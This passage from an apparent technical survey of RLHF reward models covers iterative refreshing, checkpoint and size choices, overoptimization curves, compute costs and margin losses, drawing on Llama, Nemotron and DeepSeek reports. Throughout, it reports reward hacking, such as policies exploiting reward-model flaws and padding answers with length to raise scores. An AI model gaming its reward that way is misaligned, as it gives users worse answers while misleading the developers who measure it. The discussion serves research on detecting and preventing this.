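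A model can also lose skills over repeated rounds, as V3 did. Until then, Meta had fine-tuned each version only on answers from the one before, so V3 trained only on V2's answers. Overall quality kept improving, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta's researchers noticed this by reading its answers. They then began adding the best answers from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2, to the fine-tuning data. They report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but give no figures.

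The Llama 2 paper does not establish why V3 got worse at rhyming, but a likely explanation is that rejection sampling can only pick from what the current policy writes. If V2 rhymed less often than V1, few rhyming poems would have been available to select, and V3 would have seen even fewer. Meta kept the comparisons from earlier batches in its reward models' training data throughout, so a shortage of old preference data is an unlikely cause. Refreshing the reward model on V3's answers might not have helped, since a reward model can't select rhymes that the policy never produces.

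### Checks against drift

To save money, Meta used its latest reward models to choose between candidate policies in each round and had people evaluate only the major versions. Much of the testing therefore relied on the same models used to train the policy, which is risky if the policy has learned to exploit them. Meta used several checks to guard against this.

First, three annotators rated answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale. Answers they rated higher generally got higher scores from the reward models, for both helpfulness and safety. The reward models had been trained only on comparisons between pairs of answers, so this was some evidence that a single answer's score was also meaningful on its own.

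Second, Meta scored its policies with a more general reward model trained on various public preference datasets. As in Anthropic's split-half check, a growing gap between the two sets of scores would have been a sign of exploitation. Touvron and colleagues saw none and suggested that the repeated updates might be preventing it, but they had no run without updates to compare against. The check was also not fully independent, because Meta's own reward models had been trained on public datasets too and could have picked up the same faults.

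Third, Meta sampled from both the new policy and the previous one when it collected the next batch. Annotators were already comparing pairs of answers, so this gave Meta a direct human comparison of the two policies on new prompts without extra labeling. This is probably the most useful of the checks for another developer to copy, because it relies on human judgment, happens in every round, and produces comparisons that can be added directly to the reward model's training data.

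Meta also compared its policies with ChatGPT, using different judges. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2 was ahead on both helpfulness and safety after V3. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, with a win rate of more than 60% for the latest version. In the main human evaluation, on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. Excluding ties, it won 53%. The prompts differed between the tests, so the gaps aren't exact measures of bias. But the lead shrank as the judges became more independent of training, which is consistent with the policy having partly overfit to its reward models.

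### Different kinds of round

In the newsletter Interconnects in 2024, Lambert counted five rounds of preference training for Llama 2, six for Meta's Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, and described repeated rounds as part of a new standard recipe. Lambert explained the repetition mainly on practical grounds, since labelling companies deliver comparisons in instalments and a series of small training runs lets a team find problems before it has spent its whole budget. In the later book, Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and says a smaller one costs about $500,000. The team hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team that isn't ready in time may have to spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from models it doesn't trust.

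Six rounds and four rounds sound like similar procedures, but the two companies were counting different things.

Llama 3.1's rounds resembled Llama 2's. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new comparisons in each of the six rounds, again pairing answers from two different models, and made the prompts harder as the policy improved. Each time, it trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Unlike with Llama 2, it dropped the near-ties and kept only pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". That removes the noisiest labels, but if near-ties become more common over the rounds, as they did for Llama 2, each new batch will yield fewer usable comparisons for the same money.

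Meta tried PPO but preferred direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. DPO needed less computing power at this scale and gave better results, especially on following instructions. Meta instead used the reward model mainly to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Meta also used it to filter training data, alongside a Llama model prompted to grade the same examples. The two models' scores often disagreed, and Meta got the best results by keeping an example if either score was high.

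Picking the best of 30 answers optimizes against a reward model much less than hundreds of steps of PPO do. The selected answers are at a KL distance of only about 2.4 from the policy that wrote them, by the best-of-n formula given earlier. The reward model therefore scored answers close to ones that annotators had recently compared, and Meta retrained it before optimizing against it had moved the policy much further.

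Meta also trained the reward model on every batch of comparisons but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO, so that the examples would resemble the current policy's outputs. DPO has no separate reward model to generalize from old answers to new ones. Meta does not report a test of either choice, but the combination makes sense if a reward model benefits from variety and a policy mostly needs examples of its own current behaviour.

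Nvidia's four rounds trained the policy four times. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a single reward model, trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples. Nvidia generated most of its preference pairs by having intermediate versions of the policy write answers for a model to rank. It first used a prompted language model for the ranking, then switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of the hardest chat comparisons in a public benchmark, compared with 54% for the prompted model.

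The first pass used DPO on 160,000 pairs. The other three used reward-aware preference optimization on 300,000 pairs. This variant also takes into account how far apart the reward model scored the two answers. Each pass started from the policy produced by the previous one. The answers the reward model ranked were new, but the report does not mention any new human comparisons or retraining of the reward model between passes.

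| After this pass | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Chat quality out of 10 (MT-Bench) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.7% | 7.90 | 88.5% |
| First reward-aware pass | 78.2% | 8.21 | 91.1% |
| Second | 79.9% | 8.31 | 91.8% |
| Third | 79.9% | 8.22 | 92.3% |

Nvidia concluded that the model kept improving with more passes, but most of the gain came in the first reward-aware pass, and the last one slightly lowered chat quality. This could be because the policy had already learned most of what it could from a fixed reward model, because it was trained repeatedly on similar data, or because it was approaching the limits of these benchmarks. Nvidia did not run a pass with a refreshed reward model, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

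### Reward models in reports from 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has since taken over much of the work of reward models. Developers can check a maths answer or run a program's tests and train on the result, without predicting anyone's preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model mainly this way. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the reasoning stage to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. It added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the final stage of reinforcement learning, alongside the rule-based ones.

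The labels for those rewards came partly from another model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs that the company's earlier DeepSeek-V3 had judged. DeepSeek averaged four judgments of each pair and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which removed near-ties much as Meta had done. It trained the safety reward model to classify single answers as safe or unsafe, using a dataset of 106,000 prompts. With a language model as judge, fresh comparisons take computing time instead of weeks of human labour. This makes the reward model easier to refresh, but a refresh can't correct mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

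Nvidia has published more detail on how long a policy trains against one reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters in stages, beginning with RLHF. Their reward model had 72 billion parameters and trained for one pass on 82,000 preference pairs, some from public human-labelled datasets and some they generated with other language models. Their accounts of the reward model and the RLHF stage describe no retraining.

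RLHF lasted about 800 steps, each with eight answers to each of 128 prompts, so the reward model scored roughly 820,000 answers. That is at least four times as many as in one of Llama 2's PPO runs. Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty and trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt and needs no value function.

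The researchers limited what the reward model had to judge instead of refreshing it. Prompts unlike those in its training data often made RLHF unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from the reward model's preference data. They also removed maths and competitive programming prompts, since later stages would cover those subjects with exact checks. When they left maths prompts in, the policy's score on a maths competition benchmark fell by 2%. Limiting the prompts doesn't stop the policy's answers from changing, so they relied on a large reward model to handle those changes.

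Their early experiments with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter reward model give an idea of how long a fixed reward model can remain useful. For each set-up, they reported the best policy from before training collapsed. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, and style control adjusts the result for features such as length and formatting.

| Measures used to stabilize training | Step of best policy | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard with style control |
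|---|---|---|---|
| Small KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 |
| The same, with the loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 |
| The same, with rewards squeezed into a range from −1 to 1 | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that these techniques extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Between the second and third set-ups, however, the ordinary score rose by about two points while the style-controlled score, in the last column, fell by almost one. The extra 400 steps may therefore have improved the style of the answers more than their content, though these differences are between single runs and could be noise. Even if a run remains stable, it isn't necessarily still learning something useful from its reward model.

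During RLHF with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's Arena-Hard score rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to overlap between the training prompts and the benchmark's, and partly to the reward model, which rewarded qualities that people like even when they conflicted with the instructions.

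They repaired the damage with another stage of training, as Meta had repaired V3's rhymes with other data. A program checked whether each answer followed its instructions. Answers that failed got no reward, while those that passed got 1 point plus up to 1 more from the same reward model, which kept the policy from writing poor answers that satisfied the instructions. The IFEval score rose to 83.3%. This stage added about 800 steps for the reasoning models, so one unrefreshed reward model influenced about 1,600 steps in total.

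In its newer reports, Nvidia replaces the single-score model with a generative reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 by reinforcement learning to judge answers, using public human preferences and synthetic safety data. Nvidia chose this approach because other researchers had found that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones. If so, they should stay more accurate as the policy changes and need refreshing less often. However, the tests Nvidia cites for its own model measure accuracy on fixed sets of comparisons, so they can't show how accurate it stays during RLHF.

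Nvidia used the same approach three months later. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt, so a group of eight answers needs 28 comparisons. The RLHF data came from the Nemotron 3 Nano project. Nvidia also adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus to good answers that were concise. Using rules like these to correct a known weakness of reward models is quicker than collecting comparisons in which people reject the longer answer, but it only works for weaknesses the developer has already noticed.

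*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also keeps RLHF as a separate stage, but places it after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and software engineering, whereas Nemotron-Cascade placed it first. When RLHF comes last, the reward model scores outputs from a policy that has already changed through long training on other rewards. Putting RLHF first means the policy is fresh from supervised fine-tuning, but later stages can then undo some of what it learned from the reward model.

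Generative reward models have made scoring compute-intensive. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes them as increasingly common and notes that writing answers, judging them and updating the policy now all need substantial numbers of GPUs. One of its experiments pairs a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

Public evidence on refreshing has not kept up with these changes. Lambert still recommends comparing answers from the current family of models, but notes that the need for this "is not well documented" and cites Llama 2 and early versions of Claude as support. As of 2026, no open model had been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams use AI judgments or ready-made reward models instead of collecting such data, and the balance of human and AI preferences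 used to train the latest models is unknown.

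## Comparisons of starting checkpoint and reward model size

A team that downloads a ready-made reward model inherits its developers' choice of starting checkpoint and size. Developers' reports usually state these choices but include no tests of them. Researchers have since run controlled comparisons, though many measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy with it.

### The case for sharing the policy's knowledge

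A reward model can start from a pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned model, or a model already trained with RLHF. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that they would share the policy's knowledge from pretraining. Its researchers argued that a reward model could favour hallucinations if its knowledge differed from the policy's.

A mismatch between what the policy and the reward model have learned could do harm in either direction. Suppose the policy has learned the date of a minor treaty and the reward model hasn't. The reward model can't distinguish the right date from an invented one, so its score depends on other features, such as how confident the answer sounds, and PPO may then train the policy to invent answers confidently. If only the reward model has learned the date, a guess will sometimes score high, while an admission of ignorance may not. The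 argument is plausible, but Meta did not report an experiment that tested it.

In OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the choice of starting checkpoint seemed to matter little. Mostly for historical reasons, OpenAI started the final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public language-task datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model gave similar results. But all three checkpoints came from the GPT-3 family, so the comparison provides little evidence about reward models whose pretrained knowledge differs from the policy's.

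### Checkpoints compared on benchmarks

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same preference data and searching for the best learning rate for each. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of about 3,000 preference pairs. Half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 had started from a Llama 3 model. Replacing Llama 3 with the best model of similar size improved accuracy by 3% to 14%.

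They also compared checkpoints from different stages of post-training. A reward model started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9. Starting from the same model after supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 84.2, a relative gain of 15.5%. The fine-tuned checkpoint came from Tulu 3, a set of models the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 using an openly published recipe. The gains were largest on safety, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 84.9%, and on difficult chat comparisons, where it rose from 53.7% to 70.8%. Starting from checkpoints taken after the later alignment stages lowered the overall score by 3% to 5%.

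Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, did not find that drop. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so a reward model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. They trained 120 reward models with the pairwise loss, varying the checkpoint, the learning rate, the number of passes and the data. The data came from the Tulu preference mix, with 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged, and the Skywork mix, with 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the best reward model from each checkpoint when trained on both mixes.

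| Starting checkpoint | Average | Factuality | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
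| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped here too, but by only 3.3 points, and the later Tulu stages barely changed the average. The two results may differ because of the amount of preference data. Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 10,000 pairs, whereas Malik and colleagues used 350,000, which gave training more opportunity to change what the model had learned by the starting checkpoint.

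The maths and factuality scores give some support to Meta's view that a reward model's knowledge comes largely from pretraining. The five checkpoints descended from Llama 3.1 8B score within 4.4 points of one another on factuality, and even the purely pretrained Qwen beats all of them at maths. Safety scores depend more on post-training.

The starting checkpoint can also matter more than a large difference in size. The reward model trained from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu SFT model averaged 72.2, slightly below the one trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The one trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 76.1.

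Strong language models don't always make good starting points for reward models. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues tried starting from Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason before answering. In its reasoning mode, the resulting reward model scored 46.4% on RewardBench, worse than guessing. With reasoning switched off, it scored 91.7%, still below the 93.2% scored by a reward model that started from the older Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They suspected that Qwen3's training had concentrated on maths and code and neglected general human preferences.

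A 72-billion-parameter checkpoint that other researchers had already trained on 15 million preferences did better early in training, but ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct finished ahead, at 95.2% to 94.1%.

### The same reward models in PPO

Malik and colleagues then trained policies with 17 reward models, the part of their work most relevant to the choice of checkpoint. Every policy started from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu SFT model and trained with PPO on prompts from the Tulu preference mix, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. For each reward model, they reported the best nine-task average the policy reached across several settings and points in training. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on Tulu preference data averaged 60.3.

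They also tested reward models in best-of-n sampling, using each to choose among 16 answers from the Tulu SFT model. The two kinds of test covered different sets of tasks, so the figures in the next table can be compared within columns but not across rows.

| Reward model's start and training data | Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu checkpoint; Tulu data, with or without Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
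| Tulu checkpoint; Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Tulu data, with or without Skywork data | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu checkpoint; deliberately poor reward models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest scores both on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO. The most accurate of the 17 scored 72.9 on the benchmark and produced a policy that averaged 54.5, only 0.4 points above the starting point. A Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that averaged 60.2. Repeating the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

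The two reward models trained only on Skywork data also lagged in PPO, though by less, probably because PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix that they had not trained on. In best-of-n sampling, they scored 49.2 and 50.0, lower than eight of the nine well-matched reward models. Malik and colleagues nevertheless group them with the Llama-based ones as strong in best-of-n sampling, which their own figures don't support.

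These results support Meta's advice to start the reward model from the policy's own line of models, but they don't clearly support Meta's reason for it. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are built on the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ in their post-training, so a gap in pretrained knowledge can't easily explain why one worked and the other didn't. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own line slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model could therefore reward a Tulu policy for sounding like Llama, but the experiment does not test whether this caused the poor results. The average over nine tasks also doesn't show whether any of the policies invented more facts.

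The match does not have to be exact. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the Tulu checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning, and the policies trained with them averaged 59.8 and 59.9, similar to the rest. This suggests that a developer who refreshes the reward model after each round could start the new one from a later policy instead of the original SFT model.

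Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished model. The standard single pass over the data may also need rethinking, since eight of their 18 best reward models had trained for two passes, and some that had trained for two or three did well in PPO.

The rule about matching lines of models comes from tests of three Llama-based reward models with one policy. The researchers did not test Qwen-based reward models this way because mixing tokenizers (the schemes that split text into tokens) complicates PPO. Nemotron-Cascade is a partial counterexample. Its policies began as Qwen3 base models and its reward model began as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, yet RLHF raised the policies' Arena-Hard scores by 18 to 20 points. But the reward model was nine times the size of the smaller policy, and Nvidia used only prompts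 from the reward model's training data.

### InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of InstructGPT's policies, which had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but it required more compute, and its less stable training made it a poor starting point for the value function. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

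Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to measure the effect of policy size. But OpenAI published no comparison of policies trained against larger and smaller reward models, and its early experiments may not have optimized hard enough to reveal a difference.

### How size changes the point of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured that difference with their gold reward model. They varied the proxy's size while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and used no KL penalty. To describe the results, they defined d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy and fitted a curve for each way of optimizing:

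Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward model's average score, set to zero for the starting policy, and the logarithm is natural. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces that gain.

In best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL distance of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. Choosing from more would lower quality.

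In reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, and the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model size, while β fell steadily as size increased. The next table shows the effect of reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 if α were 1.

| d | KL distance | True quality, smaller reward model (β = 0.5) | True quality, larger reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
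| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | **1.36** | 1.63 |
| 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.12 | **1.79** |
| 8.00 | 64.0 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

For the smaller reward model, α/β − 1 is 1, so quality peaks at d = e, or about 2.72. For the larger one, it is 1.5, so quality peaks at d = 4.48. Cutting β by a fifth raises the best quality by about a third and lets the policy move nearly three times as far in KL distance before quality falls. At a KL distance of 64, the policy trained against the smaller model is worse than it was at the start. A larger reward model can therefore postpone the need for a refresh.

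Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each tenfold increase in parameters brought a similar improvement. They attributed the fall in β mainly to larger reward models generalizing better to answers unlike their training data.

The researchers fitted the formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

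More comparisons also raised true quality and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly than reward model size did. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss with a larger model or more data. They found weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer could choose whichever costs less.

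The experiment is a limited guide to current practice because its largest proxy had only 3 billion parameters. A large reward model may also be able to memorize labelling mistakes that a small one can't, and the experiment would not show this because a perfectly consistent gold model supplied the labels.

### Larger reward models in later experiments

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. They trained both on the same mixture of chat, maths and code data, used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy, and evaluated the policies on ordinary benchmarks instead of with a gold model. The average score over five tests of reasoning and knowledge was 50.7 before PPO. With four sampled answers per prompt, it rose to 52.3 under the smaller reward model and 53.5 under the larger. With 16 answers per prompt, the difference shrank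 to 0.6 points.

The larger reward model helped mainly with maths, science questions and code. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, PPO lowered the score slightly more with the larger reward model than with the smaller one. On AlignBench, which tests how well a model meets users' preferences in Chinese, the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference labels.

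This limits the value of their positive result, since exact checks have replaced reward models for much of maths and code, and reward models are now used mostly for the kind of open-ended chat where the larger reward model did worse.

Wang and colleagues got a different result for chat when they developed Nemotron-Cascade. They trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model also had the highest style-controlled Arena-Hard score.

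The 7-billion-parameter reward model gave a misleading picture of progress. The training curves showed that its policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers, which explains why the policy's Arena-Hard score depended heavily on whether the benchmark corrected for style. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. Reward model size also affected subjects that RLHF was not meant to teach. The policy trained with the largest reward model scored about 3% higher on a maths competition benchmark than the one trained with the smallest, while code results differed by less than 1%.

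The measures that stabilized training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model brought no benefit with the largest one. In a test on Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter policy, the style-corrected Arena-Hard score was 89.1 with these measures and 89.4 without them.

The two projects' results for chat may conflict because they used different data and models, or because their benchmarks treat style differently. If AlignBench's judge gives long answers higher scores, a small reward model that encourages them could look better than it is. Nvidia's comparison is more informative on this point because it separates style from the rest of the score and covers a wider range of sizes, though it too seems to rest on single runs.

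The largest public reward model isn't necessarily the hardest to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models from different developers, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs in which one answer exploits a known kind of weakness. The models' average accuracies ranged from 68% to 84%, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. These models differ in training data as well as size, so the result doesn't contradict Nvidia's comparison within one model family.

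### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and improved less. Quality peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and called for a more careful study.

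Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. A strong policy has fewer mistakes to correct, and the reward model may fail to detect the ones that remain.

Recent results on exploitation are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions, with a weak language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. The share of the weak model's credit that a panel of reference judges rejected grew during training, at a similar rate for all three policies.

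By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the timing of peak quality clearly differed by policy size when the reward model reasoned before judging. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest quality of any size, but peaked at about step 130. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and two smaller ones were still near their best when the run ended. Gao and colleagues measured progress in KL distance, not steps, so both findings could hold if the larger policy covered that distance faster. In their runs, though, the larger policy covered it more slowly. A schedule for refreshing the reward model may no longer be safe after a switch to a larger policy.

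### The cost of scoring every answer

PPO usually uses four models: the policy, a fixed copy of its starting point for the KL penalty, the value function and the reward model. The reward model's weights don't change while the policy trains, so it needs only enough memory to run. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter reward model take up 14 gigabytes. Those of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes, which requires at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs.

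A value function of the same size needs much more memory because it trains throughout the run. Gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages bring the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 96 gigabytes at 6 billion parameters and 2.8 terabytes at 175 billion. OpenAI started the value function from the reward model, so a larger reward model increased the memory needed for both. Nemotron-Cascade avoided this extra memory use because GRPO has no value function.

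Generating or scoring a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, generating a token and training on it therefore takes about 64 billion operations. A 7-billion-parameter reward model adds about 14 billion for every token it scores, and a 72-billion-parameter model adds about 144 billion, more than twice the policy's total.

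Running time increases less than one would expect from these figures. A reward model reads a finished answer in one pass, which uses a GPU much more efficiently than writing the answer one token at a time. Nvidia's reward model also normally read only the final answer, not the policy's reasoning. For an output with 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, the 72-billion-parameter reward model adds about 45% to the policy's arithmetic.

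Scoring answers takes a moderate amount of compute over a whole run. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage has roughly 820,000 answers to score. If each is 1,000 tokens long, and a GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic speed for a modern data-centre model, scoring them all would take about 80 GPU-hours with the largest reward model and 8 with the smallest.

Retraining a 72-billion-parameter reward model to refresh it takes over a terabyte of memory. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since one pass over 82,000 preference pairs with 1,000-token answers would take an estimated 50 GPU-hours, while human labelling takes weeks.

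## Comparisons of margins and other changes to the loss

A larger reward model takes more compute to run throughout policy training, whereas a different loss usually adds none once the reward model is trained. Some changes to the pairwise loss use information that the plain version does not, such as how strongly an annotator preferred an answer. Others keep the scores from drifting or becoming extreme. Many published tests measure only the reward model's accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the most accurate reward models barely improved their policies, so tests that also train a policy are more informative.

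### How a margin works

Let Δ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The plain loss, −log σ(Δ), makes no distinction between a slight preference and an overwhelming one. A margin loss subtracts a number m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

The developer sets a larger margin m for stronger preferences. With m = 3, the gap between the two answers' scores has to be 3 points larger to give the same loss as with no margin.

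The gradient of the loss determines how strongly a pair changes the reward model's weights. The gradient with respect to Δ has size 1 − σ(Δ − m) = σ(m − Δ).

| Score gap Δ | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Without a margin, a pair's gradient shrinks quickly once the model ranks the pair correctly, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or by only a small gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit hard-example mining. A margin weakens this effect because training keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly. At a gap of 2, for example, the model already gives the right answer an 88% chance of being preferred, but with m = 3 the pair's gradient is about six times as large as it would be without a margin.

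With a margin, a score gap also no longer corresponds to a probability. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer answer A, and training applies a margin of 1 whichever answer wins. The average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.6, compared with 1 without the margin. The Bradley–Terry formula would convert a gap of 1.6 to an 84% preference. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so this exaggeration affects the policy's training.

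### Llama 2's margin and its removal from Llama 3

Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2's reward models, with its size set by which of four ratings the annotator chose. For ratings from "significantly better" down to near-ties, the small version used margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large version used 3, 2, 1 and 0. Meta compared both versions with the plain loss on its helpfulness test set.

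| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Near-ties | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains were largest on the clearest pairs, which Meta considered the most important for improving the policy. Overall accuracy rose by only half a point. The test set contained at most about 14,000 pairs, so each overall figure has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are small, but they are more reliable than this error suggests because all three were tested on the same pairs.

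The margin also made the reward model's scores more extreme and split them into two clusters, and the larger margin made the split more pronounced. Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes and recommended more work on calibration.

Rescaling the scores before PPO, as Meta did, doesn't remove the clusters. Suppose half the answers score around 1 and half around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster. After rescaling to an overall variance of 1, the standard deviation within a cluster is 0.45. If a margin moves the clusters to 3 and −3 without changing their width, that figure falls to 0.16. PPO then gets a strong signal to avoid bad answers but a weak one for choosing between good answers. Meta published no comparison of policies trained with and without the margin, so its evidence that the margin helps is limited to the reward model's accuracy.

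For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. Meta gave no figures, but the explanation is plausible. Labels on similar pairs are more consistent when the preference is strong, and with enough comparisons, the loss without a margin already turns that consistency into a wider gap between rewards. Meta had also discarded the pairs in the two weakest categories, so a margin could distinguish only two grades of preference.

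### Weighting pairs and adding graded ratings

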